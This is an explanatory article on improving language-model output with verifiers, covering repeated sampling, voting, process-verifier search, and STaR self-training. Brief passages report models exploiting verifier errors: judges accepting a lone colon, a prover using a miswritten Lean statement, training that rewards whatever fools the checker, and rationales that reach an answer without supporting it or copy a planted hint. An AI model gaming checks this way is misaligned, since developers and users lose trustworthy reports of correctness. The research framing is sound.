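# Improving AI output with a verifier: inference-time scaling, self-taught reasoning and the limits of human-preference judges

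## Producing answers, checking them, and two ways to use a check

Verifier-based methods get better answers out of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, by checking what it produces. The language model is the *generator*, which produces candidate answers. The *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores them, and it can be anything from a ten-line program that compares a number with an answer key to a second language model. A developer can let the generator try a question many times and keep the answers that pass, or train the generator on its own passing answers. Training on checked answers now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Most of the survey covers what goes wrong, because verifiers make mistakes, and a method that rewards whatever passes also rewards bad answers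 that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### How one question gets many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the model gives 70% to "Canberra" and 25% to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", about 70 of every 100 answers will name Canberra and about 25 will name Sydney. In a long answer, one different token near the start can change everything after it, so two attempts at the same mathematics problem may use different methods and reach different results. A setting called temperature controls how much the attempts vary. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token and the attempts come out nearly identical, so repeated tries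 would be pointless.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *rationale*, before they give a final answer. This helps because the tokens already written become input for the next ones. For example, a model that has written 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 only has to add the two results to get 17 × 24 = 408. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading a rationale as a record of how the model got its answer, since it can omit the factors that drove the answer or justify it after the fact. Many verifiers check only the final answer, so a correct answer passes even when the rationale contains faulty reasoning.

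### What an acceptance certifies

Verifiers differ in how much you can conclude when they accept an output. The common ones, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, are proof checkers, answer keys, unit tests, model judges and preference judges.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and its kernel (a small trusted program) tests every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) therefore classes proof checkers as oracle verifiers, meaning that no wrong proof gets through. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* gives an example from Problem 480 on a well-known list of questions by Paul Erdős. Whoever formalised the problem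 wrote m ≠ 0 but meant n ≠ 0, and the AI prover Aristotle used the mistake to find a counterexample that was valid only for the miswritten statement.

Mistakes in formal problem statements are common. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants and got 4,833 findings. Many of these are only warnings, and the variants overlap, but 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of hypotheses that no object can satisfy. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's library of 7,559 formal statements, whose maintainers have corrected 291 misformalisations. Nearly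 half were plain mistranslations, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis.

A formal statement can accurately translate a source that is itself wrong. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a paper on a problem in geometry, a GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours looking for errors in the Lean code and found two bad assumptions taken from the literature. One was a false published claim that the project had formalised correctly, and the other was a formal statement that did not match its source. Even when the proof and the statement are both correct, the statement may be easier to prove than the one people care about. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Nguyễn, Buzzard, Xue and others, contains an example. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, judged Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 correct but pointed out that Erdős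 had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass without the ordinary kernel check. Newer set-ups are much stricter. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use a tool that replays the whole proof through the kernel and requires the theorem to match a trusted copy exactly. People still have to read the theorem's short statement, but that is much less work than refereeing a long proof. They can also read it in advance. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*.

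Checking against an answer key establishes less, only that the final answer matches one that somebody believes is correct. The checking program has to extract the answer from the text, tidy it and decide whether it equals the reference answer, and its mistakes are usually in rejecting correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and fed them to four widely used checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Many of the rejections were due to formatting alone, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. One configuration also accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand.

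Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they check its behaviour only on those inputs. A median function that mishandles lists of even length will pass if every test list has odd length. How many errors the tests miss depends on who wrote them and how many they wrote. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, cut measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Tests can also require details that the task never specified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a benchmark built from real software repairs, in which at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working code. The audit covered problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark had flawed tests.

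A verifier that is a model is called a *judge*. It reads the question and the answer, sometimes alongside a reference solution, and returns a verdict. It can handle formatting differences such as a full stop or a line break, and it can assess things that no program can. But its acceptance doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Symbols like this, or stock phrases that introduce a solution, raised the rate of wrong acceptances to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024.

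A *preference judge* learns from many human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A high score means that an answer resembles the ones people picked. A typical wrong acceptance is a fluent, confident answer that contains a false claim but scores above a plain, correct one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, reserves such learned scores for work where no program can check correctness, especially open-ended helpfulness, and advises developers to make the task checkable whenever possible. A preference judge ranks answers but has no natural pass mark, so somebody has to choose the score at which an answer counts as good enough.

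### Counting the mistakes

Two numbers describe an accept-or-reject verifier. Take a generator that produces 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and a verifier with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All answers | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. The share of accepted answers that are correct is 36 out of 48, or 75%, and depends on the generator as well as on these two rates. If only 10 of the 100 answers had been correct, a verifier with the same two rates would have accepted 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones.

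Real verifiers can differ widely on these measures. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, the rule-based checker would pass about 36 of the correct answers in the table and none of the wrong ones, while the judge would pass about 34 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Some models are much stricter than this judge. The survey also lists AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

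Measuring either rate requires independent knowledge of which answers are correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses a stricter verifier to decide this, and acknowledges that a false positive rate of zero then applies only to the cases tried. Xin excludes crashes from the error rates, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise have a false positive rate of zero.

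### When checking is easier than producing

This effort is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid only means looking through 27 rows, columns and boxes for repeated digits. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some patience, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the author of a proof has to discover a whole chain of valid deductions, while the reader only has to check each step. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychologists' distinction between recalling something and recognising it, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

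*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that when a question has a single correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check a candidate, by producing the answer and comparing the two. The reverse is generally impractical, since someone who can only check would have to go through possible answers one at a time. The argument fails when many answers are acceptable, because the producer needs to find only one of them, while the checker has to separate the barely acceptable from the barely unacceptable.

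There is some evidence that language models are better at checking answers than producing them in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard problems, and their marks agreed with human annotators' more often than their steps had been correct. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models caught some of their own errors. The evidence for plain facts is mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier tests that found no gap between checking and producing on a set of trivia questions, and in its own experiments the gap appears only at certain levels of exposure to a fact during training.

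Even in mathematics, many answers are harder to check than a Sudoku solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no graph or polynomial that a program could test. If somebody can state the problem in Lean, a formal proof makes checking easy again.

The quality of a short story is harder to check. A language model can write a competent story in seconds, but someone has to read two stories to decide which is better, and another reader may disagree without either being mistaken. People can recognise good stories that they could not have written, so checking probably still has some advantage over writing, but nobody can write down the rule they use. A business strategy is hard to check for a different reason. The real test of a plan for entering a new market is to carry it out, which takes years, and the result also depends on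 luck and what competitors do. The rejected plans are never tested. A program can reliably confirm that the story has 2,000 words and that the plan's budget adds up, but these checks don't measure whether the story is good or the plan will succeed.

### Selecting answers or training on them

Selection happens at inference, when a user asks a question. The system draws several answers, runs the verifier on each and returns one that passed. Drawing ten answers uses about ten times the compute of drawing one, and this repeats with every question because the model itself doesn't change. Training uses the verifier earlier, before users ask their questions. The developer draws answers to a large set of practice questions, discards those that fail, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the remaining ones more probable. The changed model can then answer with a single draw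 and no verifier.

Whether training or selection uses less compute depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a training run uses as much compute as sampling nine million answers, and suppose (generously) that it brings the same improvement as selecting from ten samples per question. Selection requires nine extra answers per question, so the two methods use equal compute after a million questions. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a mathematician with one hard conjecture never will, and does better to sample more answers. Developers can also combine the methods by sampling repeatedly from a model already trained on checked answers.

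Some verifiers suit only one of the two uses. An answer key covers only questions that someone has already answered, so it works well for training but can't help pick the answer to a new question. A proof checker works for both uses, and so do unit tests if someone writes them for the new program.

Verifier errors also have different effects in selection and training. A wrong acceptance spoils one reply in selection, but in training it becomes an example to imitate. If the verifier errs in a regular way, the model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers for mathematics beat rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but were easier to exploit once a model trained against them, so accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to how well a verifier will work as a training signal. Wrong rejections remove some correct examples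 from training. They do less harm in selection, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, because the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer.

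## More compute on one question: repeated sampling, revision and guided search

Selecting answers is easiest to analyse when the verifier never makes a mistake, like a proof checker working on a correctly stated theorem. Selection then succeeds whenever the generator produces at least one correct answer. Fresh samples from the same model are independent, so if each is correct with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the *coverage* of N samples, which many papers call pass@N.

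| Chance of success in one attempt | Coverage with 10 samples | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it needs 69 samples for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer and about 300 for a 95% chance. If its chance of solving the problem is exactly zero, taking more samples doesn't help.

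### Why the average solve rate misleads

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average solve rate greatly overestimates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, on 128 problems from the MATH collection of competition problems. The model's attempts succeed 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's own solve rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

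For example, a model that solves one problem in 54% of attempts and another in none also averages 27%. Ten samples will almost certainly solve the first problem but never the second, so coverage stays at 50%. Something similar happens whenever solve rates vary across problems, because additional correct solutions to an easy problem don't increase coverage.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Iyengar's samples come from an earlier experiment on how far repeated sampling can go. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 independent solutions per problem from two Llama-3 models on four tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), MATH, formal proofs in Lean and programming contests (CodeContests). In a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, the model has to resolve real issues from software projects by editing the code so that the project's unit tests pass. Each attempt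 is a long session with tools, so they stopped at 250 per issue, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, at a time when the best system solved 43% in a single attempt. On MATH the smaller Llama model reached 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, so it eventually got the right answer to nearly all of the 44 problems it almost never solves. Even Pythia-160M, a tiny model that succeeded in 0.27% of its attempts on MATH, reached 57% coverage. But every Pythia model scored zero on the programming contests after 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data included too little code.

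Some of the successes on GSM8K and MATH could be lucky guesses, because an answer counted as correct if the final result matched the key. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the answer format. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that many later papers use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would include the right one with a probability above 99.99%. Brown and colleagues read 105 rationales that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model solved in less than a tenth of its attempts, where luck would matter most. Guessing isn't a concern for the Lean proofs. For 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, the unit tests could give different results on the same code, but the findings were similar when those issues were left out.

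Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DeepSeek figure counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's tests, and a developer with a new bug often has no such tests yet.

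On most tasks, −log(coverage) fell roughly as k^(−b), where k is the number of samples. This quantity is close to the share of unsolved problems when coverage is high. On MATH, a hundred times as many samples cut the unsolved share about elevenfold, from 17.1% to 1.56%, which corresponds to a b of about one half. This is puzzling because the failure probability for a single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k, which is much faster.

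Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by plotting the Pythia models' results on each MATH problem separately. The failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only in the average across problems, because some problems have extremely small solve rates. Let p be the chance that a model solves a given problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b). They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires such a tail of very hard problems.

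A developer can therefore estimate the distribution of solve rates from a modest number of samples and use it to forecast coverage with many more samples. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method produced about a tenth as much error as extending the coverage curve. The forecast still depends on an assumption about the hardest problems, since a few hundred failures on a problem look the same whether its solve rate is one in a million or zero.

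### Choosing an answer without a verifier

High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. Without a verifier, the usual method is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. On the 128 MATH problems, Iyengar finds that majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Brown and colleagues report that majority voting stopped improving at around 100 samples, as did two methods that used a learned reward model.

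As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among a thousand samples is then almost always wrong. If the model answers another problem correctly only 10% of the time but its mistakes are all different, the vote is almost always right. With an exact verifier, the model would solve both problems, because only one sample has to be correct.

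Voting works much better when the generator is strong. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) took 32 samples per AIME 2025 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Single samples were right 51.9% of the time and majority votes 66.6%. Choosing the sample that a small learned verifier scored highest (best-of-32) gave only 60.8%, since a large pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. Combining the vote with the scores gave 69.1%, and scoring the answers added only about 2% to the compute.

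A verifier can also use agreement between solutions directly. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained one that reads all the parallel solutions together, which raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. A variant scores intermediate answers while the generator is still writing, so the system can stop as soon as one scores high enough. It matched the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time.

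### Imitating solutions or checking them

A developer can also do without a verifier by training a model to imitate worked solutions, including long ones with false starts and corrections, and then letting it write more tokens per question. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training that uses a verifier. In the paper, a verifier-free method learns from n expert solutions, while a verifier-based method learns from n of the model's own attempts, each with a reward. Both models then have a budget of H tokens per question. The reward is 0 for each token until the model reaches the correct solution and 1 for each token after that, so reaching the solution sooner gives a higher total reward.

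The gap between imitation and verifier-based methods can provably grow in proportion to √H, where H is the token budget. With n training examples, imitation falls short of the best expert by at least about H/√n in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in step with H, so that n = H, imitation's shortfall grows as √H and the verifier-based method's stays constant.

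The proof assumes two things about the model before training. Its solutions to the same problem must vary widely in how many tokens they need, which makes them hard to imitate. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its own average, because otherwise there are no better solutions for the rewards to identify. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in Llama models on MATH, where best-of-N with a trained verifier needed an eighth of the test-time compute to match imitation. But imitation was about two percentage points better on the problems where solutions varied least, partly because the learned verifier made mistakes.

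The term "verifier-free" can mislead, because expert solutions often come from sampling a model and keeping the attempts that reached the right answer, which already involves checking answers. In that case the theorem compares imitating the successes with learning from rewards on both successes and failures.

### Revising the previous answer

Repeated sampling starts from scratch each time. A generator could instead try to improve on its previous attempt. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They gave the model either only its latest answer or all its earlier ones. Independent sampling did better than both methods for the same number of solutions.

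They tested three explanations. One was that independent samples benefit from a vote or best-of-N selection at the end, whereas a chain of revisions returns its last answer. Giving the chain the same selection narrowed the gap on programming problems but didn't close it, and on AIME the gap remained or even grew with a perfect selector. Another was that long inputs confuse the model, so they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% with the longest padding and 62.2% with none.

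The explanation that held up was that models explore less after reading an earlier answer. They wrote shorter rationales and often returned nearly the same solution. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with the same faulty argument, when the correct answer was 735. On AIME, asking the model to find problems in its previous answer worked less well than telling it to answer again.

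The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates coverage when one attempt copies another. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, two independent attempts give 51% coverage. If the second attempt has an 80% chance of copying the first and is otherwise independent, coverage is only 34%.

In Gu and colleagues' programming experiments, chains of revisions did worse than independent samples even when the model received error messages from failed tests. New information like this should make revision more useful, but on one problem Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same test and submitted the same program three times in eight attempts.

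*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result. On GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 models, successive refinement beat majority voting over parallel samples. The results may differ because *The Sequential Edge* gives both methods the same compute, while Gu and colleagues give them the same number of solutions. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the revised solutions used fewer tokens, so some of the advantage of independent samples may have come from extra compute.

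### Longer reasoning or more samples

A model can also use extra tokens to write a longer rationale for a single answer. Let p be the chance that a rationale of some length leads to a correct answer, and q the chance for one twice as long. If the verifier is exact, one long attempt is better than two short ones only if q exceeds their coverage, which is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². When p is 10%, q has to exceed 19%, and when p is 50%, q has to exceed 75%. If short rationales never work, any longer one that sometimes works is better.

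The advantage of one long answer over many short ones is clearest in long computations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests models on tasks with many steps that depend on each other. Majority voting over short answers from Gemma 3 models did little better than a single short answer and much worse than a written-out rationale, even though the vote used as many tokens in total as the rationale. Voting can correct occasional errors, but it can't supply intermediate results that none of the short answers worked out.

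On mathematics problems, longer reasoning improves accuracy only up to a point. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made distilled DeepSeek-R1 models continue reasoning by replacing the marker that ends the rationale with the word "Wait". In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. When they divided the same token budget among independent rationales and took a majority vote, accuracy was up to 20% higher.

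Ghosal and colleagues think that extra reasoning makes the model's answers more varied. When the model's usual answer is wrong, some variety makes the correct answer turn up more often, but past some point most of the additional variety consists of wrong answers. In line with this, the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) rose as the researchers inserted more "Wait"s.

Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is artificial, but rationales of natural length show a similar pattern. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several rationales for the same question. Choosing the shortest improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing at random, while choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. This doesn't prove that length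 causes errors, since a model that has taken a wrong approach may need longer to finish.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same rise and fall in accuracy across many studies. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that accuracy starts to fall at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) warns against treating such results as evidence against longer reasoning in general, because a model may need a long rationale to solve a hard problem at all.

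The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude models of that year became less accurate as they reasoned longer on mathematics questions with misleading details. OpenAI's o-series models stayed above 95% accuracy on the same questions when they chose their own reasoning length.

The evidence favours longer reasoning until a single rationale has a fair chance of solving the problem, and then parallel samples if there is a good way to choose among the answers. Parallel samples are also faster. A model writes tokens one after another, as *Parason* (2026) points out, so a rationale ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to write, while ten separate rationales can be written at the same time. *Parason* also describes a growing number of systems that combine both approaches by splitting a rationale into parallel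 branches and merging the results.

### Scoring partial answers

Repeated sampling wastes compute when an attempt goes wrong early, because the generator still writes the rest. A *process verifier* scores partial answers, so the system can abandon a bad start. For a pass-or-fail task, the ideal score is the probability that the generator's final answer will pass the check if it continues from that point. Developers can estimate this probability by letting the generator complete many partial answers, recording which completions pass, and training a model to predict the result.

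Checking each step can take far less computation than checking only finished outputs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task in which the generator writes a string of letters, choosing a, b or c at random each time, and a string passes if it contains no c. A string of 50 letters passes with probability (2/3)^50, so sampling whole strings takes about 640 million attempts on average. With a process verifier that rejects each c as soon as it appears, the generator needs to draw only about 75 letters.

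Beam search is a simple way to use such scores. It extends each of several partial answers in a few ways, keeps the highest-scoring results and repeats. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fail even with exact scores. When answers can be better or worse rather than just right or wrong, a partial answer's score is an average over all its possible continuations. A partial answer with one excellent continuation and many poor ones therefore gets a low score, and beam search may drop it.

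Sequential Monte Carlo allows some answers with weaker starts to survive. Zhu and Lu (2026) describe the method in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. The generator writes the first step of, say, 100 answers, and the process verifier scores them. The system then draws 100 times from this pool with replacement. An answer's chance in each draw is proportional to its new score divided by its score one step earlier. Promising answers get several copies, and most weak ones disappear. The generator adds another step to each copy independently, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete.

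### How small scoring errors add up

Process verifiers are usually learned models, so their scores are slightly wrong at every step, and these small errors can compound over a long answer. If each step carries a 1% risk of discarding every partial answer that could still succeed, only 37% of searches can still succeed after 100 steps.

Verifier errors can skew a search's results even when every final answer passes. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the letter task with a verifier that scores strings ending in "a" slightly too high. If those scores are 10% too high, the search picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In a string of 10,000, the search would produce about 5,240 a's, while an accurate search would produce 5,000, give or take 50 or so. The two searches would almost never produce strings with similar numbers of a's,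 although neither would ever include a "c".

Zhu and Lu worked out how accurate the scores need to be. If the scores are right, a partial answer's score equals the average score of its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the generator is to take them. If the two can differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε at each of T steps, the error over the whole answer can reach a factor of (1 + ε)^T. Over 100 steps, that is nearly 14,000 when ε is 10%, but only 2.7 when ε is 1%.

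They proved that if ε is of order 1/T and scores don't change too much from one step to the next, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows polynomially with the length of the answer. They also proved that if the errors are larger than this, the computation grows exponentially in the worst case. An answer with twice as many steps therefore needs step scores that are roughly twice as accurate.

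Beam search and sequential Monte Carlo only move forward, so they can't recover a good start once they have discarded every copy of it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can also delete its latest step. This helps, for example, when the verifier's scores lag one step behind. Such scores can't help choose the next step, but they show whether the previous step was a mistake, and a search that can backtrack can then undo it.

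VGB treats partial answers as points in a branching tree and takes a random walk through it. The chance of moving forward to a particular next step is proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result. The chance of moving back is proportional to the score of the current partial answer. (Half the time, the walk stays where it is, which the mathematics requires.)

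With these rules, if the final check is exact, errors in the intermediate scores change how long the walk takes but not the relative frequency of the complete answers. Multiplying the forward and backward weights by the generator's probability of writing the current partial answer gives each connection in the tree the same weight in both directions. In the long run, a random walk on such a tree visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete answer has only one connection, whose weight is the generator's probability of writing that answer times the final score, so it doesn't depend on the intermediate scores.

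The repair takes time, because the guarantee needs a number of moves that grows roughly as H³ for an answer of H steps, or H² with a refinement. The experiments are also small. On strings of 32 brackets that had to balance, no competing method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety with the same number of calls to the generator. In another test, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function, and VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths than a forward-only search did. Whether backtracking is worth the extra time for long proofs or large programs remains open.

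### What an exact check makes possible

With an exact checker, a system can search as much as its compute budget allows without raising the risk of accepting a wrong proof. This also holds for new mathematics, such as OpenAI's Lean proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. A Lean proof's validity doesn't depend on the search that produced it, so the proof alone doesn't show whether the system used repeated sampling, revision or guided search.

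Exact checking also works for software if somebody states the desired property formally. For example, a machine-checked proof can show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Unit tests would have to try every one of those inputs to show the same thing. The proof doesn't extend to larger inputs.

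## STaR: training a model on its own reasoning that reached the right answer

A developer can also use a verifier to choose training data. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that trains a model on its own rationales and uses an answer key to decide which ones to keep.

STaR addressed a shortage of training data. Models answer better when they write a rationale first, but most question sets include only the answers, and paying people to write the rationales is expensive. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question, is cheaper, but it usually gave worse results than fine-tuning a model on the answers alone (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set). STaR starts with a few worked examples and has the model write rationales for the remaining questions.

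### One round of the loop

The inputs are a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with correct answers, and about ten example questions with rationales. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model reads the examples and then a question, and writes a rationale and an answer in the same style. It does this for every question in the set.
2. The model tries again with the correct answer marked in the question. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*.
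3. A program compares the answers from step 1 with the key and keeps the rationales that led to correct ones.
4. If the model got a question wrong in step 1 but reached the correct answer in step 2, the program keeps the second rationale and removes the hint from the question.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything the program kept.

The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and this repeats until accuracy stops rising. Step 5 is ordinary language-model training. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the loss as the negative log-probability of the rationale and answer given the question, so training makes each token of the kept text more likely.

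Each round trains the original model afresh, and the previous round's model only supplies the rationales. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, but later evidence on the choice is mixed. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found that starting afresh gave similar accuracy on the training task and much better accuracy on other tasks. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, found that continuing from the latest model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. Much of that gain came from one set of causal reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. On the other five sets in their main comparison, it rose by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

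### Showing the model the answer

Without rationalization, the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly, and progress stops when it can't solve any new ones. Explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it, so the hint lets the model produce rationales for questions it can't yet solve. The program then removes the hint, so the model trains as if it had worked out the answer alone.

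The benefit is clearest in arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, an openly available six-billion-parameter model, add numbers of up to five digits while writing down each column's sum and carry. With only examples in the prompt, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. Without rationalization, the model was generally poor at sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds of STaR, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. In a longer run that introduced longer sums from the 20th round, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training.

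In arithmetic, a wrong column or carry nearly always makes the final sum wrong, so checking the answer also filters out bad reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, however, a model that knows the answer can name it whatever its reasoning. A random sample of GPT-J's rationalizations before any fine-tuning contains several that passed the filter without supporting their answers. Asked which state has blue ridge mountains called Blue Mountain, the model wrote only that the answer must be a state with mountains, and then named Pennsylvania. Another rationale discussed capital cities and concluded that a courthouse stands in the centre of town.

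In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't forget how to use them. The model learned that the hinted answer was always correct. On one question, its reasoning supported "airport", but it answered "train station", the option in the hint.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) measured a similar effect in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, using a different training method in which a second model is given the answer and learns to write rationales for it. They compared its text with what the main model would write without the answer, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In one run, the divergence was about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer began and about 42.5 nats after that point. Having the answer had hardly changed the second model's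 reasoning, and the model had learned to add the correct answer at the end.

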